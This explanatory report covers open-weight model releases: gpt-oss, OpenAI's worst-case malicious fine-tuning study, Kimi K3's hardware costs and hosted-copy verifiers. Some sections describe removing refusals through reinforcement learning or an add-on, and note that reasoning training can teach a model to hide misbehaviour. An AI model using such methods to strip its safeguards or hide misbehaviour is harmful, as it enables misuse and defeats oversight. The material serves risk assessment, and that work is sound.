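OpenAI did not publish the training data, the training code, a 16-bit version or the base model, which is the model as it was before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, reason and refuse some requests. Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, a newsletter article from launch day, objected most to the lack of base models. It argued that researchers get the most use from dense base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and would find the two gpt-oss models, both low-precision mixtures of experts, hard to work with.

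The 16-bit copies that circulate online are not OpenAI's originals. When Hugging Face user michalkucer asked in *Clarification needed* where one of them came from, its publisher, Unsloth, replied that it had converted the 4-bit weights to 16-bit. Conversion does not restore the precision lost in rounding, so the 0.42 in the example, which was rounded to 0.375, is still 0.375 in the 16-bit copy.

People still convert the weights to 16 bits before fine-tuning, because rounding to 4 bits would erase the small changes that each training step makes. Most published examples do this and lose the 4-bit format's savings in memory and speed, according to LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025). At 16 bits, gpt-oss-120b takes up 234 GB, and running it with OpenAI's *gpt-oss* code requires four H100s instead of one.

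A second round of training can bring the model back to 4 bits. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* describes fine-tuning at 16 bits and then training further while simulating the 4-bit rounding. This method raised gpt-oss-20b's pass rate from 30% to 98% on a test of whether it wrongly refuses requests. According to the download page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, the larger model can be fine-tuned on one H100 node. Full fine-tuning would need about 1.9 TB of memory at the standard 16 bytes per parameter, or three such nodes, so OpenAI presumably means a method that needs less memory, such as LoRA.

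Without the original 16-bit weights, nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much accuracy the model lost in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. However, OpenAI ran all its published evaluations in that format, so the scores apply to the file that users download, whereas R1's published scores did not apply to its 4-bit copies.

Researchers want base models partly to learn what the later training changed. Within two weeks of the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, had made a substitute for the base model of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, by training a small add-on with ordinary web text. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports that the result no longer reasoned step by step by default and answered requests that the original refused. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried, which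 is evidence about what a model memorises. Morris said he had approximated the base model's behaviour but had not recovered its weights. Some habits from OpenAI's later training remained, so researchers studying the substitute could mistake them for properties of the base model.

OpenAI was more open about the models' reasoning, which users can read in full. It did not train the models to keep that reasoning free of objectionable content, because earlier research had found that such training can teach a model to hide misbehaviour. Researchers can therefore use gpt-oss to test methods for monitoring a model's reasoning.

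### Two delays and a worst-case test

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had wanted the company to stop being on the "wrong side of history" over open models (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025). He postponed the release twice. In June 2025, he said that something "unexpected and quite amazing" had come up, a reason unrelated to safety (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, 2025). In July, a week before the new date, he delayed it again for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*).

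Developers of earlier open models, including Google and Meta, had reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that determined attackers will modify the model. The team, all at OpenAI, therefore took the role of an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss-120b further but could not build such a model from scratch.

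OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with requests it had refused, and gave it extra training in either biology or cybersecurity. Refusals fell to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. The two subjects come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI left out the framework's third category, AI that improves itself, because the model was far from the limit and fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that.

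For comparison, the team used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. In biology, it also used three open-weight models, an updated DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The table gives results for the retrained gpt-oss-120b on four biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
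| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 1 point higher | similar to Kimi K2 | above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | lower | slightly above R1 | below the median expert (42%) |
| Long written answers on biological threats | lower | no clear difference from any of the three | above the experts' approximate score (20%) |
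| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | lower | significantly higher than all three | below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web browsing.

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, but this seems to have made little difference. After the team removed refusals from o4-mini, whose training data had no such cut, the two models scored about the same in biology.

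Extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. On professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text, the retrained model scored 3 points below o3 and did not clearly beat the original gpt-oss-120b. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

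OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI says the findings informed its decision to release.

### The case for release, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model, and OpenAI can't take them back, so OpenAI should judge the most dangerous version an attacker could plausibly make.
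2. That version stays below High.
3. Open models of similar ability are already available, so this release adds little risk.
4. Releasing the model is therefore acceptable.

Judging the altered model seems reasonable, since OpenAI removed the refusals easily and Morris's add-on had much the same effect on the smaller model within two weeks. But OpenAI may not have found the real worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and restoring the biology material OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. The attacker they modelled also had a limited budget. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method, notes that nobody asked it to consider a richer actor, such as a biology start-up that did major retraining and then published the result.

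The test measured what OpenAI could get out of the model in mid-2025. The weights are permanent, and people keep improving the software around them. If poor time management stops a model from completing an attack, better software might partly make up for it.

Whether the model stays below High depends heavily on how OpenAI sets the threshold. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so performance on it seemed especially important. Outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a safety signal the other tests did not.

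OpenAI's claim about added risk is the most contestable part. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, so the rivals' worst cases are probably worse than their scores suggest and the real gap is smaller, which supports its conclusion. But gpt-oss clearly beat every open rival on TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures the models could not have found online. The test has only 52 questions, so a small lead would not normally be statistically significant. "Does not substantially advance the frontier" is a fair summary of the biology tests as a whole, but not of the TroubleshootingBench result.

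Test scores also don't measure how easily people can run a model. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, points out that gpt-oss is much cheaper and easier to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, though he is unsure whether this matters for misuse. It probably matters little to the attacker in OpenAI's study, who can afford a server, but more to novices, the people the biology threshold is about. Kimi K2 needs about 500 GB even at 4 bits, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they did not measure.

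The comparison with other open models also becomes easier to pass as those models improve. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, and SecureBio found the retrained version generally stronger. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, although the model itself had not become any safer. OpenAI might have released it anyway, but it attributes much of this conclusion to the two newer models.

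Each release then raises the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer allows itself to beat the best open model by 3 points on some dangerous skill and calls that insignificant. After ten such releases, open models are 30 points better, though no single release counted as significant. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers must also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold is meant to limit absolute risk, and Mowshowitz thinks combining an absolute and a relative limit is the right rule. He also concedes that one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors release whatever they like. But an absolute limit prevents this gradual increase only if the developer keeps to it even after a competitor has crossed it.

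Even if all of this holds, a small added risk of misuse isn't enough to make a release acceptable. The release must also bring some benefit, and it can do harm in other ways. Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed less about the test results than about the release's other effects. Mowshowitz called the release a huge mistake, mainly because he expected Chinese companies to train their own models on gpt-oss's visible reasoning and catch up faster. By Mowshowitz's account, Greenblatt put the chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as High at about 25%, but thought that releasing it made people safer on balance.

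### What outsiders could check

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, commented on the method before the release. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the study, details of the training data and an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and more training material on that skill.

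METR made 17 of the recommendations. It describes its task as deliberately narrow. Suggestions had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the draft study and the final one.

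METR was not satisfied about the threshold and asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, along with the reasons behind them. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but not the thresholds OpenAI compared them with. This is a serious gap because the argument depends on an absolute limit.

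Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, because OpenAI used its own training software, some private data and tests, and a checkpoint slightly earlier than the released one. It also did not publish the retrained models, which was sensible, since they were built to be dangerous. Anyone with enough hardware can still retrain the released weights. If they produced a much more capable model, that would show OpenAI's estimate was too low, but a failure would prove little, because OpenAI had better tools.

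Other reactions to the process were fairly favourable. Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who praised the company for doing the fine-tuning and for publishing the recommendations it had rejected, but complained that it had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models and then dropped the commitment. David Manheim, who opposes releasing the weights of frontier models, thought the company had acted about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar".

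Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their method. In August 2025 Mowshowitz saw no sign that Meta or DeepSeek considered, before releasing their models, what malicious fine-tuning would do to them. It isn't clear that any developer has since published an equivalent study before releasing a model's weights, in which it retrained the model for misuse and compared it with rival open models. A company could also run such a test and keep the results private.

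## Kimi K3: free to download, 64 accelerators to run

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July for anyone to download free. Most of the weights are stored in MXFP4, the 4-bit format OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, but K3 takes up about 24 times as much memory as that model. The company recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, which would cost about $12,600 a day to rent.

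K3 was the strongest open-weight model when it launched. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, gave it 57 on its general index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2 and 44 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher.

### Eleven days between the service and the weights

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, offered the model through the company's website, apps and API, and promised the full weights by 27 July. The only reason it gave for the delay was that Moonshot was working with "inference partners and open-source maintainers" to settle technical details and make the rollout reliable. Inference partners are companies that run models for customers, and the maintainers look after free programs for serving models, such as vLLM. Moonshot gave no safety reason for the delay, whereas OpenAI had spaced out the releases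 of GPT-2 to study misuse. The delay also made Moonshot the only seller of K3 for eleven days.

The engineering reason is believable, because existing software could not serve K3 well. In 69 of its 93 layers, a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing key-value cache with a fixed-size summary that changes with every token. The other 24 layers keep an ordinary cache. This makes texts of up to a million tokens practical to process, but it makes reusing earlier work harder. Chat and coding programs send the whole conversation again at each turn, and a server saves time by reusing its cache for the part it has already processed. The server can cut an ordinary cache off at any token, but it can't recover an earlier summary from the current one, so it has to copy the summary before the next token changes it. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) puts one layer's summary at roughly the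 size of an ordinary cache for a few thousand tokens, so copying it at every token would quickly fill the memory.

Moonshot shared the design before the release and worked on the caching with vLLM's developers. vLLM now copies the summaries at the end of each prompt, since the next turn usually begins with the same text. It can also copy them at fixed intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens, or when the same opening appears a second time.

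Other companies worked on speed. NVIDIA wrote fast routines for the new layers, and AMD got the model running on its own chips. Inferact, which did much of the vLLM work, trained a small draft model that predicts the next seven tokens, which K3 then checks in a single pass. On 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, this raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, improved Moonshot's attention code for the H100, and the vLLM team tested the changes on newer chips within a day.

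Moonshot published the weights at midnight UTC on 27 July. Some sources give the date as 26 July because it was still the 26th in the United States, as Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* explains. vLLM added support for the model on release day. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot also released the technical report, the attention code, a library for passing data between experts on different chips, and tools for running AI agents at scale. Moonshot withheld the full training data and parts of the training process, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

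The company released the weights under its own Kimi K3 License. The more permissive MIT licence covers only supporting code, such as the communication library MoonEP, described in Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library*.

### Where the 1.56 terabytes come from

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and 896 experts per layer. The router picks 16 of these experts for each token. Each layer also has two shared experts, which process every token. At MXFP4's 4.25 bits per weight, 2.8 trillion weights would take 1.49 TB, but the download is about 1.56 TB.

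Most of the difference comes from parts that Moonshot left at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists them from the model's configuration file: the attention matrices, the shared experts, the one layer without a router, the output layer and the part that processes images. According to the same file, each expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million weights, and 92 of the 93 layers have 896 such experts. Diogenes' *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the technical report, gives a more exact total of 2.78 trillion parameters for the model. Subtracting those 896 experts per layer leaves 57 billion for everything else.

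| Part of Kimi K3 | Weights | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts the router chooses from | 2,723 billion | 4.25 | 1,446 GB |
| Everything else | 57 billion | 16 | 114 GB |
| Total | 2,780 billion | 4.49 on average | 1,560 GB |

The calculation also explains an error in early reports about the number of active parameters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, published before the weights were released, estimated 50 billion. That is exactly 16/896 of 2.8 trillion, so the estimate seems to have counted only the experts the router picks, which hold about 49 billion weights per token. Nearly all of the 57 billion weights outside the 896 routed experts are also used for every token, which brings the total to the model card's 104 billion.

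The 16-bit parts make up 2% of the weights but greatly affect speed. For each token, a single user's machine has to read about 26 GB of expert weights and 111 GB of 16-bit weights. Applying 4.25 bits to all 104 billion active parameters would give 55 GB and overestimate the top speed by a factor of 2.5.

### The smallest machines that can hold it

Moonshot has not published a minimum configuration, as the cloud company Northflank points out, but vLLM's developers have. According to their launch post, K3 barely fits on one server with eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips also work. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a deployment recipe from launch day, lists two nodes of eight H200s each as another option, with 2,256 GB of memory in total. It would take at least 20 H100s to hold the weights alone, or 24 with a fifth more memory for running the model.

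The model's hardware requirements are easy to misjudge. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user who had written a hardware guide insisted that the published weights were in 16 bits and that a compressed version needing 1,540 GB would run on eight H100s. Another user replied that eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, and that Moonshot had already trained the model for 4-bit weights. The first user then corrected both mistakes.

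### Why Moonshot recommends 64

In the launch post Moonshot recommends a "supernode" of 64 or more accelerators, meaning a group joined by links fast enough for it to work like one very large server. The company's explanation is a single sentence: running the model becomes more efficient when more chips share fast connections. The main reason is the number of experts. When many people use the model at once, each of them adds one token per step, and the router spreads those tokens over 896 experts:

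average tokens per expert = simultaneous users × 16 ÷ 896 = simultaneous users ÷ 56

With 64 users, an expert gets 1.1 tokens per step on average. If the router's choices were random, about two-thirds of the experts would get at least one token, so the chips would read about 970 GB of expert weights to produce 64 tokens. With 3,584 users, each expert gets an average of 64 tokens each time the chips read its weights. K3 is therefore cheap per token only with thousands of simultaneous users, whose conversations also need memory. The experts take up 181 GB of each chip when spread over eight chips but only 23 GB when spread over 64, which leaves far more room for the conversations' caches.

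Spreading the experts across many chips creates network traffic. In each of the 92 layers, the software sends a token's data to the chips that hold its 16 experts and then collects the results, so each new token takes 184 exchanges. Moonshot reduced the load by shrinking each token's data from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts. Ordinary network links between servers are still much slower than the links inside a supernode, and vLLM's developers warn that network bandwidth can limit each user's speed in large setups. One overloaded chip can also delay all the others, so Moonshot built MoonEP to divide the work evenly.

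Long texts add to the memory needed. According to the configuration file, the 24 layers with an ordinary cache each store 576 numbers per token, which comes to about 14 GB for a million tokens at 8 bits per number. That is small for a model of this size, but the simplest way to use eight chips, called tensor parallelism, splits every matrix among them and leaves each chip with its own copy of the cache. A million-token conversation therefore takes up about 116 GB across the eight chips. vLLM's developers have since added a layout that divides the cache among the chips, and they reported 40% higher throughput in early tests. Large services also use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers, because the two jobs place different demands on the hardware. One arrangement the vLLM team tested has 8 chips for reading and 16 for writing.

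None of this helps a person working alone very much. In vLLM's tests without the draft model, one user got 111 tokens per second on eight GB300s and 118 on sixteen, a gain of 6% for twice the hardware. The recommendation of 64 accelerators is therefore advice for companies that sell access. A researcher running a few prompts at a time can use the smallest setup that holds the weights.

### A 2.5-bit copy for one older server

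Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, too little for the original weights. On 5 August QuantTrio, a group that compresses open-weight models, published a version that fits, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*. QuantTrio lists its size as 899 binary gigabytes, or 965 GB. The experts average 2.5 bits per weight, and all other weights stay at 16. Of the 92 layers with experts, the first 32 use 3 bits, the next 59 use 2 and the last uses 4.

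On one node of H200s, the copy generated about 57 tokens per second for a single short request, and a total of 800 to 900 for 64 simultaneous requests. It could handle a text of up to 728,640 tokens. It needs QuantTrio's own version of vLLM.

How much ability the copy lost is unknown. QuantTrio ran no benchmarks of the model's answers and advises users to test it on their own work before relying on it. It did measure how far the compressed weights are from the originals, as a fraction of the originals' typical size. The error was 0.04 at 4 bits, 0.18 at 3 and 0.45 at 2. Nearly two-thirds of the expert layers are at 2 bits, so a typical weight in them is off by almost half. However, rounding errors partly cancel, and the 2-bit versions of DeepSeek's models lost only about 1% to 11% on ordinary benchmarks.

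QuantTrio's method also uses no sample text, whereas many others first run some text through the model to find out which weights matter most. A reasonable first check would be to run the science test GPQA Diamond on the compressed copy and compare the score with Moonshot's 93.5%. Until somebody does, a surprising result from this copy is weak evidence about K3 itself.

The copy would also fit on the National Deep Inference Fabric's H200 node, although the service would first have to support QuantTrio's software.

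### What it costs a researcher

Rental prices vary widely. Cyfuture Cloud's *Rent NVIDIA B300 GPU* gives a median of $8.23 per hour for a B300 across 67 providers, with Oracle charging up to $18. For H200s, Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* quotes $50.44 per hour for an eight-chip node at CoreWeave, a large cloud company. Both pages come from companies that rent out chips, and the prices date from July and August.

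Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for hosted access. Running K3 on Artificial Analysis's nine standard evaluations took about 132 million output tokens and cost an average of $0.94 per task.

| Option | Cost | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 B300s for a day | $12,600 | Serving the original weights to many users; reading and changing activations; training small add-ons |
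| 8 B300s for a day | $1,580 | Running the original weights for a few users; reading and changing activations |
| 16 H200s for a day | $2,420 | The same, on older chips |
| 8 H200s for a day | $1,210 | The same kinds of work, but on the 2.5-bit copy |
| Nine standard evaluations through Moonshot's API | $1,980, plus input | Reading answers and written reasoning |
| 100 tasks of that kind through the API | $94 | The same, on a smaller sample |

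The first row covers the chips but not necessarily the connections between them. Eight ordinary B300 servers have 64 chips, but they form a supernode only if the provider has linked them with the fast connections Moonshot has in mind, and those may cost more.

Even that setup is too small to retrain the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, standard training would take about 45 TB of memory, the combined capacity of 560 H100s. Researchers who wanted to see how much training removes K3's safeguards would have to use LoRA or find a much larger cluster.

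Older chips don't save money. In October, Amazon charged $47.76 per hour for a node of eight H100s, according to IntuitionLabs' regularly updated *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). K3 would need three of those nodes, which together would cost about $3,440 a day.

For anyone who only wants answers, the API is usually the better buy. One person using the compressed copy around the clock would get about 4.9 million tokens a day for $1,210 at CoreWeave's rate, while Moonshot charges $74 for the same output. With 64 requests running all day, the node could generate 69 to 78 million tokens, which would cost $1,040 to $1,170 from Moonshot, still slightly less than renting the node from CoreWeave. At Hyperbolic's price of $3.49 per chip per hour, or $670 a day, a fully busy node is cheaper than the API, if the researcher is content with a copy of unknown quality.

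Rented machines also cost money before the model is running. At 60 MB per second, the download takes over seven hours, and leaving 64 B300s idle for that long would waste about $3,800. It makes sense to download the files to rented storage first and add the chips later. Starting the model also takes time, and vLLM's instructions for AMD chips allow up to two hours for it.

Testers can also get misleading scores from K3, whether they run it themselves or use a hosted version. The vLLM team found that it generates long reasoning before answering, so low scores often occur because a limit on output length cut the answer off. Moonshot warns that K3's quality can become very unstable in long conversations if the user's software doesn't send back all of its earlier reasoning. Researchers who cap the output or drop earlier reasoning to save tokens may therefore underestimate the model.

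The reason to rent accelerators is to get access to the model's internals, which costs less than the recommendation of 64 accelerators suggests. Ten hours on eight B300s cost about $660, and the UK's AI Security Institute needed under five minutes to run its lie-detection probes on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. Most of the effort would go into software. Researchers would have to adapt their tools for reading activations to K3's new kinds of layer, and few small research groups have an engineer who can do this.

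Some analysis of K3 needs no accelerator. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) had predicted that, in leading models, the share of layers with access to every earlier token would stay within a certain range. Its check of K3 used only the configuration file, a short text file that anyone can open. Of K3's 93 layers, 24 have this access, or 25.8%, which is slightly above the predicted range.

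### Who has hosted it and who has run it

Until 27 July, Moonshot's own service was the only way to use K3. That day, five American and European hosting companies were ready to offer it: Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean. The Chinese article *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) lists them and adds that Huawei announced support on its Ascend chips. vLLM's developers also name Alibaba Cloud and Modal among their partners. By late November, 11 companies were selling access, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. Moonshot's price had not changed, although Artificial Analysis now recommended Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro instead of K3.

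Fewer groups have shown that they run the weights themselves, and most of them work on serving models. The vLLM team tested K3 on GB300s and got 93.9% on GPQA Diamond, close to Moonshot's own score. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, runs it in a public benchmark of chips. As of October, vLLM's recipe, *Kimi K3*, included settings from those benchmark runs for 16 and 32 NVIDIA GB200s, instructions for two to four AMD servers, and a link to a version for Huawei's chips. QuantTrio ran its compressed copy on H200s. All these groups already had the hardware or could rent it as part of their business.

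Most others cannot afford to buy the hardware. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) priced 64 accelerators at more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million at 7 yuan to the dollar. At full load they would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can deliver. The writer advises small companies to pay for the API.

On Hugging Face, one user estimated that 22 new H100s would cost $550,000 to $660,000. Another planned to link 16 DGX Sparks, small NVIDIA desktop computers, for a total of about $100,000, but had not yet got K3 running on them. A third offered a crate of beer to anyone near Norfolk, England, who could show K3 running at home.

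## The Kimi Vendor Verifier: whether a hosted copy is the released model

Most researchers who test Kimi K3 have to use a hosting company, and they cannot prove from a reply which weights produced it. In 2025, Moonshot AI published the K2 Vendor Verifier, a test anyone can run on a host, after hosted copies of its earlier model Kimi K2 had behaved inconsistently.

### What a host can change

A host may round the weights to fewer bits or override the user's settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classified 36 hosted copies of two medium-sized open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Eight ran at 4 bits, and nine had no stated precision. Six ignored the user's temperature setting, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. Two hosts inserted their own instructions before the user's text.

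*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found in data from late 2025 that hosts may also set a lower limit on text length than the model's own. Some hosts sent an empty reply with a code that means success, which a testing program could easily record as a wrong answer. Most of the team work on AI Ping, a service that directs users to hosts, so they have an interest in showing that hosts differ.

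Occasionally the customer gets a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged OpenAI's price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The study covered unofficial resellers, so it is weak evidence about established hosts of open models.

### How the 2025 verifier works

The first verifier tests tool calling, in which a model writes a request in a fixed format for outside software to do something, such as search the web. Moonshot recorded its own service's responses to 4,000 conversations, and the tester sends the same conversations to a host. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the guide to a version with 2,000 of the requests for Kimi K2 Thinking, shows one of them. In it, a user rambles about an AI-generated picture, and the model is allowed to search the web or fetch a page. Moonshot's service answered in plain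 text, so a host loses marks if its copy calls a tool.

The main score measures how often the host's copy and Moonshot's agree on when to call a tool:

F1 = 2 × shared calls ÷ (2 × shared calls + extra calls + missed calls)

A second score is the share of the host's calls that follow the declared format. EvalScope gives an F1 of 0.73 as the rough pass mark. This mark is well below 1, presumably because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so even Moonshot's service would sometimes give different results for the same request.

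vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts what happened when an engineer ran the verifier on Moonshot's own published weights, using vLLM to serve them.

| Copy of Kimi K2 | Tool calls | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| Published weights on vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 |
| Published weights on vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

The weights were correct, but the software around them caused failures. A chat program uses a template to turn a conversation into one long text that marks whose turn it is. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the text instead of replying. When an earlier message was empty, the template inserted a piece of code in its place. vLLM also discarded tool calls whose labels differed slightly from Moonshot's format. Moonshot fixed most of the failures by correcting its template.

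After the repairs, the copy shared about 1,086 calls with Moonshot's service, made 239 extra ones and missed 188. Its F1 of 0.84 was above the 0.73 mark, but 24% of its calls were still invalid. Many of these were for tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool. The service also cleans up the labels of earlier calls before the model reads them. Neither safeguard is part of the weights, so a host can run the released model unchanged and still get worse results than Moonshot's service.

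### The current version, and who runs it

Moonshot released a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a large share of the odd benchmark scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings. Further checks found widespread differences between other companies' services and Moonshot's own. The new version has six parts.

| Test | Faults it should catch | Score of Moonshot's service |
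|---|---|---|
| Settings check | Wrong sampling settings | pass required |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | Broken image handling | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro, questions about images | Errors in preparing images | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs | Cache faults and rounding errors that build up in long answers | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | The same faults as in 2025 | the reference |
| SWE-Bench, programming tasks | Faults in long coding sessions | not listed |

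Running everything took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each. Outsiders can't run the SWE-Bench part, which Moonshot has not published because it depends on a separate testing environment.

The verifier first checks whether a host refuses any request that changes the temperature or four other fixed settings, according to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*. This requirement protects ordinary users from poor output, but a host that lets researchers vary the temperature fails the check even if its weights match the released model's.

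Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests and also serves as the reference for those tests. In its 2025 newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, it presented the verifier as a way to choose a provider and also said its own API gave "a major performance boost" in tool calling, citing tests by Andon Labs. But Moonshot has good reasons to want hosts to do well, because bad copies damage the model's reputation. It lets hosts test models before release and helps fix the free software they use. It also promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but the announcement of the current verifier lists scores only for Moonshot's own service.

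### Comparing two sets of answers

The published weights make a more neutral reference than the developer's service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from weights they ran themselves and from a host, and tested whether both sets could have come from the same model. Their measure counts the positions at which two answers match:

distance = average matches within the reference set + average matches within the host's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

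Suppose a prompt asks for a book's place of publication, publisher and year, and each copy answers three times.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | London, Pocket, 1981 | Paris, Martin, 1990 | London, Pocket, 1975 |
| Host | Boston, Martin, 1988 | Boston, Martin, 1988 | Boston, Martin, 1985 |

On average, two answers from the published weights match in 0.67 places, two from the host match in 2.33, and an answer from the weights matches one from the host in only 0.33. The distance is 0.67 + 2.33 − 0.67 = 2.33, whereas two samples from the same model should give a distance near zero.

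To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the six answers into two new groups of three and recalculates the distance. Of the ten possible divisions, the real one gives the largest distance. Chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, which is too often to conclude that the copy differs from the released model, so the tester needs more answers. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77.4% of quantized or watermarked copies (watermarked copies are altered so that their text carries a hidden pattern).

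Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models from nine companies in summer 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. A copy failed only if its outputs differed from those of the published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 did. Perplexity's copies failed every test, while those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed them all. Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together AI, but according to the paper the company saw no results before publication.

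Answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of the published weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Three sample answers from Perplexity all named the same publisher and year, while the reference answers varied. Either a lower temperature or altered weights could explain this, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

### What these tests miss

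Mild rounding is hard to detect from text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the answers of 8-bit copies from those of the originals. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing, whereas similar classifiers are right about 98% of the time when the models are unrelated. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that its method also failed to detect 8-bit copies of two of the three models tested, but was better at detecting hidden instructions designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The hidden instructions matter more for safety research, because an 8-bit copy that no test can distinguish from the original will probably behave much like it.

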